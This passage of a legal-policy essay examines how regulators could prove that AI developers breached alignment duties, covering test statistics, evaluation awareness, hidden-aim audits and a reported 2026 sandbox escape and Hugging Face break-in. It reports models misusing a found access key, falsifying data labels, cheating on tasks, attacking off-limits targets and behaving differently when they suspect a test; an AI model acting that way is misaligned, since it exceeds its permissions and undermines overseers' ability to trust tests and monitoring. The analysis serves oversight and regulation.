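### An outside attacker and a faulty product

Misalignment also differs from poor security because a misaligned model's behaviour comes from the training its own developer gave it. Wyndham and British Airways were victims of crimes, though they had made those crimes easier. The developer therefore has less of an excuse than Wyndham, and usually could not argue, as the Bulgarian tax agency unsuccessfully did, that somebody else was to blame.

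Security duties became enforceable partly because attackers used the same methods against one company after another. Specialists learned which precautions worked, and regulators could point to earlier victims. Misaligned behaviour may vary more between models than attacks did between companies, and it may change when a developer trains a new version. Precautions that contain agents carry over to new models better than training methods do, because a blocked network connection works regardless of the model's goals.

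Repairs to ordinary software are also easier to check than repairs to AI models. After a company installs the update for a known weakness, an engineer can repeat the attack and confirm that it fails. If a developer retrains a model that used to disable its monitoring software, the model may have stopped doing so entirely, or it may have learned to stop only during tests.

A dishonest employee might be a closer comparison. An AI agent often has a valid login and permission to use the company's systems, so a firewall or multi-factor login would not stop it from misusing them. DFRLab excluded breaches caused by insiders, so we can learn little from its figures about how the FTC handles such cases. Companies protect themselves against insiders by limiting each person's access, recording what people do and requiring a second person to approve large payments. These measures would all work with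 an AI agent, although it can act much faster than a person can approve its actions.

Before bringing its first case, a regulator could publish these measures in a short guide, like the FTC's 2007 guidebook. The guide could recommend, for example, that developers isolate agents during hacking tests, give them only the access a task requires, investigate every alert within a stated time and keep the records. It would not have to define alignment. A developer that ignored the guide and then lost control of an agent could not plausibly claim it had no notice.

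## What can tests prove about whether a model is aligned?

A court deciding whether a model is aligned would want to know how the model tends to behave, including in situations nobody has tested. Inspecting a model does not reliably reveal this, so the evidence comes mostly from running it and watching what it does.

Tests can often prove that a model did a particular bad thing, but not that it never will. Specialists disagree on how much tests reveal about its aims.

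### Proving a particular act

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Astra, a model it released in September 2026. In one test, OpenAI had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff's work, using simulated tools. One task was to help a user with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access key in a running service's settings and, without asking permission, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

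An investigator can prove an act like this from a log. If the developer has kept the model and its settings, experts for both sides can also repeat the test, and so can a regulator with the power to evaluate models, such as the EU's AI Office. They may need hundreds of runs because a model's answers vary. But if Astra took the key in 20 of 500 runs, nobody could plausibly deny that it sometimes does this.

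With proof of the act, a court would still have to decide whether taking the key conflicts with human values (Clause A), whether the developer omitted a practicable precaution (Clause B) or whether the model failed a test in the Annex (Clause C).

### What a clean record shows

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

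After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can therefore say only that the model probably fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. A model that failed once in 1,500 would still have nearly a 14% chance of passing all 3,000. The remaining uncertainty matters a lot for a popular product:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
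|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The 95% is how often this method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular model is safe. A judge therefore could not simply compare it with the civil standard of "more likely than not".

Tests are good at finding frequent faults but poor at ruling out rare ones. OpenAI published an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave a near-final version of Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 500 runs, it would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so even a very small test would have exposed the problem.

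### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and drawn at random from the situations that matter. Three thousand variations on the same ten prompts mostly show how the model behaves on those ten prompts.

In another 20,000 of Apollo's runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, and Astra produced no false ones. By the rule of three, its failure rate in that situation was probably below 1 in 6,600. Without the explanation, its rate was 17 in 10,000, more than ten times that limit. Both results are sound, but a developer that published only the 20,000 runs with the explanation would mislead readers without saying anything false.

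Something similar happened when OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this did not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that Astra attacked outside targets during the institute's own simulated hacking challenges, where internet access seemed to be on by accident. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when it had no instruction about whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when it was told more explicitly not to use it.

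Testers can reduce this problem by sampling from real use, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of the 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600. That figure is more informative than one from invented scenarios, but OpenAI's engineers do not use a model the way a hospital or a bank does. Customers may also find new uses for a model after its release, which testers cannot sample in advance.

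### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is even harder to interpret if the model can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave better than usual during a test, as drivers slow down near a speed camera.

Apollo found that in 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test, compared with 27.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, at the same setting. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the setting that allowed the most reasoning. Because of these high rates of awareness, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

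Anthropic also checks a model's internal computations for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, this method connected such awareness to a choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the paper points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A court would need to know that before deciding how far to trust the audits.

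Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

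Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often suspected a test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that the tests only approximately matched the real cases. Still, a court could not correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test makes the model look better than it is.

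Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested probably understates how often models recognize tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model was sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, acknowledged that the model's "monitorability" had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. A person or program reading Astra's reasoning is less likely to notice misbehaviour, partly because Astra often writes less reasoning. OpenAI also maintains that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and points out that it received about half as many serious flags on the staff coding tasks. Both claims may be true. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the models' written reasoning, so Astra might have received fewer flags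 partly because the monitoring program had less to read.

### Searching for hidden aims

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by hiding something for them to find. In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic trained a model with a secret aim of exploiting flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four groups of auditors then investigated the model without knowing about the aim. The three groups that could examine the model's internals and its training data all discovered it. The fourth group could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find the aim.

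Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and not to confess to it. The auditor, an AI agent, made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The most useful tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined a model's internals were less useful, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples, and hardly at all if those models had also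 had the more effective training against confessing.

These numbers may be too pessimistic, because the auditor was a fairly small model and a stronger one would probably do better. But it also started with the information that there was something to find, which a regulator's auditor would lack. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence for the developer. If an audit produces ten guesses, most of them may be wrong, so they aren't strong evidence for the regulator either. The regulator could run more tests to confirm them, but it would then be back to proving particular acts.

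People may agree on what a model did but disagree about what it was trying to do. When Astra took the access key, it might have been willing to evade controls, or it might have assumed that anything the user had not forbidden was allowed. OpenAI attributes such misbehaviour mainly to over-eagerness and interpreting instructions too permissively. Its monitoring program found no sign that either model was following a broader misaligned plan.

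Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. A prosecutor would want to use this evidence because it resembles the guilty knowledge that many crimes require. The developer could call experts to dispute what "aware" means for a program and whether tools for reading a model's internals are reliable. The experts could cite AuditBench, where two common tools of this kind provided little benefit.

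### Is alignment undecidable?

The obstacles so far are practical, but Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that there is also a mathematical one. They claim that alignment is "undecidable", meaning that no program could correctly determine, for every possible AI system, whether it is aligned.

Their argument assumes there is a judge, a program that decides whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose there were also a perfect verifier, which could inspect any system and predict whether all its answers would satisfy the judge. A programmer could then build a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the verifier predicts that the system is aligned, the system gives an unacceptable answer. If it predicts misalignment, the system gives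 only acceptable answers. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so a perfect verifier cannot exist.

This is an application of Rice's theorem, which covers almost any question about what programs do, even whether a program will ever print the letter X. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the theorem cannot settle in general whether a machine has a given trait.

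A court would not need to resolve this dispute, because it would be judging one model, not every possible system. Melo and colleagues themselves argue that engineers can build systems with provable properties, for example by combining components they have already proved safe. Engineers could also add a filter that checks each answer with the judge and replaces any unacceptable answer with a harmless one. The combined system would always satisfy the judge, as long as the model always finishes its computation.

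If a model accepts inputs of a fixed size, somebody could in theory check every input. But there are roughly 10<sup>301</sup> possible inputs of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text. Filtering the model's answers avoids this difficulty but requires a program that can recognise an aligned answer, and nobody has written one for human values. Filters work better for narrow properties. For example, if all of an agent's payments must pass through a filter that blocks any above £1,000, an engineer may be able to prove that the agent cannot make a larger one.

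A developer's lawyer might still tell a court that mathematicians have shown that alignment cannot be proved, so the law demands the impossible. The regulator could reply that Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, and courts already decide whether such software is defective.

### What each clause would need tests to show

If Clause A means that a model must never act against human values, one confirmed act would prove a breach, but passing any number of tests would not prove compliance. If the clause means that a model must have good aims, each side would call its own experts, and the court would have no settled method for choosing between them. Tests would be much more useful if the legislature replaced the clause with maximum failure rates for listed acts.

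Clause B depends less on what tests can prove about the model, because it concerns actions and precautions. A regulator would not have to show what the model was trying to do. Clean results would not prove that the model would never misbehave, but a developer could use them to show that it had looked for problems. The court could then ask whether 300 trials were enough if 30,000 would have cost little more. A bad result would also count against a developer that ignored it. After seeing 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, for example, a developer could not claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

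Under Clause C, the regulator only has to show whether the model passed, but the Annex would need careful drafting. If it required 1,000 trials without a failure, a model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would have a 37% chance of passing. If the provider were allowed three attempts, the chance of passing at least once would be 75%. The Annex should therefore count every attempt, including rehearsals. A looser pass mark, such as the 90% in China's general test, needs far fewer trials but would be useless for assessing the risk of rare disasters.

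The Annex should also let examiners replace the scenarios regularly. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

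## How could a regulator prove a breach?

An inspector who finds that a restaurant left raw chicken out overnight does not have to prove that it made anyone ill. A regulator of AI could likewise prove what a developer did, knew and reported, and leave the model's aims out of the case. There are at least six ways to do this:

| What the regulator shows | Evidence it needs | Developer's best defence | Clause it fits |
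|---|---|---|---|
| The developer left out a required step | The written requirement and records that reveal the gap | The requirement did not cover this model or this test | C, or B if the step was obviously practicable |
| The developer filed a false or incomplete report | The report, and logs or messages that contradict it | It did not know, or the law did not require a report | None as drafted, but a reporting duty could accompany any of them |
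| The developer ignored a known warning | Dated alerts, messages and minutes | The warning looked minor at the time | B |
| The developer left out a precaution that comparable developers use | Other developers' procedures and the cost of the precaution | Its own model or tests were different | B |
| An incident happened that careful developers normally avoid | A record of the incident, and proof that the developer controlled the conditions | A careful developer could have had the same accident | B |
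| The model misbehaves in the regulator's own tests | A preserved copy of the model and a result that others can repeat | The test was unrealistic | C, or A if the act was flagrant |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's published report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face contains much of the evidence a regulator would want. According to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone), the company gave its agents broad hacking assignments to measure their abilities. It switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products because it intended the agents to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. By 26 May the agents had reached the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team noticed. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company let the evaluation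 continue. In July the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and downloaded source code, among other things.

A regulator applying Clause B would probably build its case on the warning in May. It would ask for the team's messages and find out who read them and who decided to continue. OpenAI has conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It added that this was clear "with the benefit of hindsight", which would be its best defence. The agents had found some Hugging Face login details around the time they reached the internet, but OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the later break-in.

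That defence would be fairly weak. The danger was that agents with hacking skills and no safeguards would leave the sandbox, and OpenAI's staff had seen them do it, so the regulator would not have to show that anyone foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI would be in much the same position as Exolum, the British pipeline company that did too little about a suspected leak.

The regulator could also rely on a step the company didn't take. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the models lacked systems that automatically review and block risky activity. The company could reply that it wanted to see how far the agents would get, and that blocking them would have spoiled the test. This is a good reason to remove safeguards inside the sandbox, but it doesn't explain why nothing stopped the agents from leaving it. Clause C governs only release, so the legislature would have to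 add a rule about how developers run tests.

### Comparisons and inferences

A regulator can prove that a precaution was practicable by showing that comparable developers took it. In the Hugging Face case, though, the most obvious comparison may help OpenAI. Its main rival, Anthropic, disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI could therefore argue that its precautions were no worse than Anthropic's.

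Courts don't have to accept the argument that a company took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Radios were cheap and people already knew they worked. The same is true of ordinary network controls.

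Sometimes the incident itself is evidence of carelessness. In the English case *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a customs officer outside a warehouse. The judges held that a court may infer negligence if the defendant controls the thing that caused the accident, such accidents do not normally happen when people take proper care, and the defendant offers no explanation.

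In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the European Court of Justice refused to treat a data breach as proof of bad security, since a determined attacker can defeat good security. An agent's escape from a sandbox is stronger evidence of bad security, because the developer controls both the agent and the sandbox. The weaknesses that the agents also exploited in Hugging Face's systems do not explain how the agents got out of OpenAI's, though OpenAI could mention them in its defence.

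How strongly an incident suggests carelessness depends on how often careful developers have the same accident. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers are careless, and that half of the careless ones lose control of an agent in a year. If 8 of the 80 careful developers also lose control of one, 10 of the 18 developers with an incident were careless, or 56%. If 32 of the careful developers do, the share falls to 10 of 42, or 24%. An incident would then be a reason to investigate, but would not show that carelessness was more likely than not. Nobody knows the real figures. Inferring carelessness is probably reasonable when an agent escapes through an unguarded connection, but much less so when a model deceives a customer once in a million conversations.

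After an incident, the developer could also argue that the model was only doing as it was told, because Clause B prohibits omissions that let a model act "against the intentions of those responsible for it". Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said in September that reviews of logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. He was arguing that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, but under Clause B his statement could help the defence.

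The regulator could reply that OpenAI told its agents to hack test targets, not another company, and that one of them described the exploit as outside its intended scope. But the clause would avoid this dispute if it listed unwanted results, such as unauthorised access to other people's computers, and required precautions against them.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider can break the ban even if it never intended its system for this purpose. The regulator has to show that such output is a reasonably foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and that the system lacks adequate safeguards. It can prove the first point by running the system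 and the second by examining the safeguards. This approach would work less well for agents that seldom misbehave, because testers might not be able to reproduce the misbehaviour.

### Reports that leave things out

To prove that a provider broke the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, the regulator needs only a reliable record of what happened and either the provider's report or proof that there was none.

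OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but by mid-September had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

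OpenAI's best defence is that neither incident was serious enough to require a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers results such as death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but Euractiv notes that the threshold is not entirely clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one on future incidents. A law requiring developers to report every time an agent left its test environment would be much easier to enforce, because the regulator would not have to assess the damage.

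A developer could also say that it did not know what its agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some incidents from the press. Ignorance may excuse an incomplete report, but under Clause B the developer would be admitting that it had not monitored its agents properly.

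### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use four main powers against providers of general-purpose models. They roughly increase in severity, from asking questions to imposing fines.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider has complied. It must state the purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline, according to Mondaq. A provider can be fined for refusing (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

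Companies have some protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may force a company to hand over documents that incriminate it, but not to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. If the same principle applies to the AI Act, the Commission could demand OpenAI's messages from May and ask when managers read them, but it could not require the company to confirm that it was negligent.

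Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation. The panel needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

With this power, the Commission no longer depends on companies volunteering access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes that dependence in May, when OpenAI had offered access to one of its models but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement.

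The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators demand the model's source code and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. They may also demand access to the computers it runs on and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they are using it. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This should make it harder for a developer to discover the test questions and train the model to pass them.

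In the Hugging Face case, evaluators could put the same model in a secure copy of the original sandbox and count how often it tried to escape. The result would show whether the July behaviour was a fluke, though not whether OpenAI had been negligent. OpenAI might reply that it had since retrained the model, so an alignment duty should require developers to preserve a copy of any model involved in an incident. If the model did not try to escape, that would be weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the model might have recognised the test.

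The AI Office may struggle to find people to do this work. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers in at least the previous twelve months when assessing their independence. Some of the best-known evaluators, such as METR, have worked with the companies they would be evaluating.

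Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk, without proving that the provider was at fault. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

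Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to the file. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine.

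### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed them on 29 August, which may explain the difference. Some of the requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

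On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

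On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* in Diário de Notícias. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

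These are good questions for a regulator that wants to avoid arguing about a model's aims. A full list of incidents would reveal any that a company had failed to report, and the answers about changed practices would identify precautions the company could have taken earlier. A company might reasonably object that improving its security after an accident does not prove that its earlier security was negligent. American courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements when a claimant uses it to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs.

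By early December 2026 the Commission was still at the first stage of enforcement and had not announced a fine or a finding of non-compliance against either company. An open letter from several non-profits and two members of the European Parliament, which Uuk summarises, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter also warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

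### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that have not yet reached the market. A provider must also have placed a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu argues that these definitions together leave a gap, because the models that escaped control were still in internal testing.

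A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which reported the statement, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

The official's answer makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent can do as much damage as a released one, but it is hard to reconcile with the law's wording. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and a model that breaks into somebody's server has not been supplied to anyone. If the Commission based a fine on the official's reading, the company could object that the Commission was unlawfully extending the offence by analogy.

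The Commission has two better arguments. One is that several models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and Metz and Stone describe only the second as unreleased. If Sol was already on the market, the exclusion for models "before" they reach the market would not obviously apply to it. But the unreleased model did most of the work, and OpenAI could argue that a version of Sol without safeguards was still a research model.

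The other argument concerns future releases. When OpenAI releases a model, it must have assessed and reduced its systemic risks, and it could hardly do so properly while ignoring what the model did in testing. If OpenAI later releases the unreleased model, or one based on it, the Commission could then examine whether OpenAI had dealt with the problem. Waiting for a release avoids the dispute about definitions, but it would not help against a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

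American state laws depend less on release. Huxiu points out that the Illinois law explicitly mentions development, although the main disclosure duties still apply at deployment. To avoid the problem, a legislature writing Clause B should state that the duty begins when training begins and covers every test.

### What a fine would require

Suppose the Commission wanted to fine OpenAI for failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as Article 55 requires. It would have to show that:

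- the Act covered at least one of the models involved at the time;
- the risk of agents escaping and attacking other systems was a systemic risk at EU level, even though Hugging Face is an American platform;
- OpenAI's assessment of that risk, or its precautions, fell below what the Act requires;
- the failure was intentional or at least negligent.

The events of May would be good evidence of inadequate precautions and of negligence. The Commission could also use the safety chapter of the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, to show what a provider could reasonably have done.

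Timing is another obstacle. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the break-in. OpenAI could argue that EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when it acted, and that no fine applied in July. The Commission could reply that the Act had announced the fines two years earlier. A court might accept either argument, so a fine for conduct after 2 August would be much less likely to be overturned.

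An inadequate answer to an information request would be the simplest breach to prove. If OpenAI told the Commission that its agents had caused three incidents, but its logs recorded eleven, the Commission would have to prove that the answer was wrong and that OpenAI was at least negligent. It would not have to prove that any model was misaligned or that any incident was a systemic risk, yet the maximum fine would be the same as for a breach that required such proof.

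### The new product liability rules

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem of proof in compensation claims. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

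Suppose a family uses an AI agent to manage their heating. The agent turns the heating off during a frost while they are away, and the pipes burst. The family can show the court the temperature records and the agent's settings, but they don't know why it turned the heating off.

If those facts make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The order must go no further than is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

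Even if the company hands over everything, the experts may be unable to explain the agent's behaviour. The court must then presume a defect if the family has shown that one is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. One of the directive's recitals mentions cases where claimants would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can still rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that a power cut had turned off the heating.

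The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and a company is not liable for a product it has not placed on the market.

### Could a regulator use the same presumptions?

A regulator needs the directive's disclosure rules less than an injured family does. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 before it has a case, and American regulators have similar powers. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae, and it later ordered Anthropic executives to testify.

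The presumption against a company that withholds evidence would be useful, though, and fairly easy to justify, because a developer could avoid it by keeping its records. An alignment duty could require developers to keep the logs of every test for five years. If a developer deleted the logs of an incident, a court could presume that the logs would have shown that the developer was warned. The law would have to specify in advance which records to keep, and it should make an exception for accidents such as a fire. It also should not penalise a company for refusing to answer a question that *Orkem* protects it from answering.

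Presuming a breach because the technology is complicated is harder to justify. The directive helps people who have suffered a loss and know little about the product, whereas a regulator can inspect the model, question its developer and hire experts. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a wrong compensation order moves a loss from one party to another, while a wrongly upheld fine punishes an innocent company.

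European human rights law allows some presumptions against the defendant, even in criminal cases. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man who had collected a trunk containing cannabis from a Paris airport said he hadn't known what was in it. French customs law presumed that people who possessed smuggled goods were guilty. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the French courts had examined the evidence and not applied the presumption automatically. It held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

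A presumption that a model was misaligned would probably exceed those limits. Nobody can yet prove that a model has good aims, so the developer could not rebut it. A presumption that the developer had failed to take a precaution would be fairer. The regulator would first have to prove that an agent had left its test environment, and that a published guide recommended a precaution against this. The developer would then have to prove that it had taken that precaution or an equally effective one. The developer would know in advance which precautions mattered, and could prove its case with ordinary engineering records.

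The law could also require more proof for more serious consequences. An unexplained escape might justify an order to stop using the agents until the developer finds the cause. A fine should require proof of a specific omission, and prison should require proof of personal fault beyond reasonable doubt, without any presumption of fault.

Developers also need to see the evidence against them, which could be difficult if the regulator compares them with their competitors. Suppose the European Commission claimed that Google had a better sandbox than OpenAI and relied on Google's confidential documents to prove it. Under the Commission's procedural rules, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for OpenAI could normally read the unredacted versions. OpenAI's own engineers, who would know best whether Google's design could have worked for their tests, might see only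 a version with the important details blacked out. The case would be fairer if the Commission relied on precautions it had already published.
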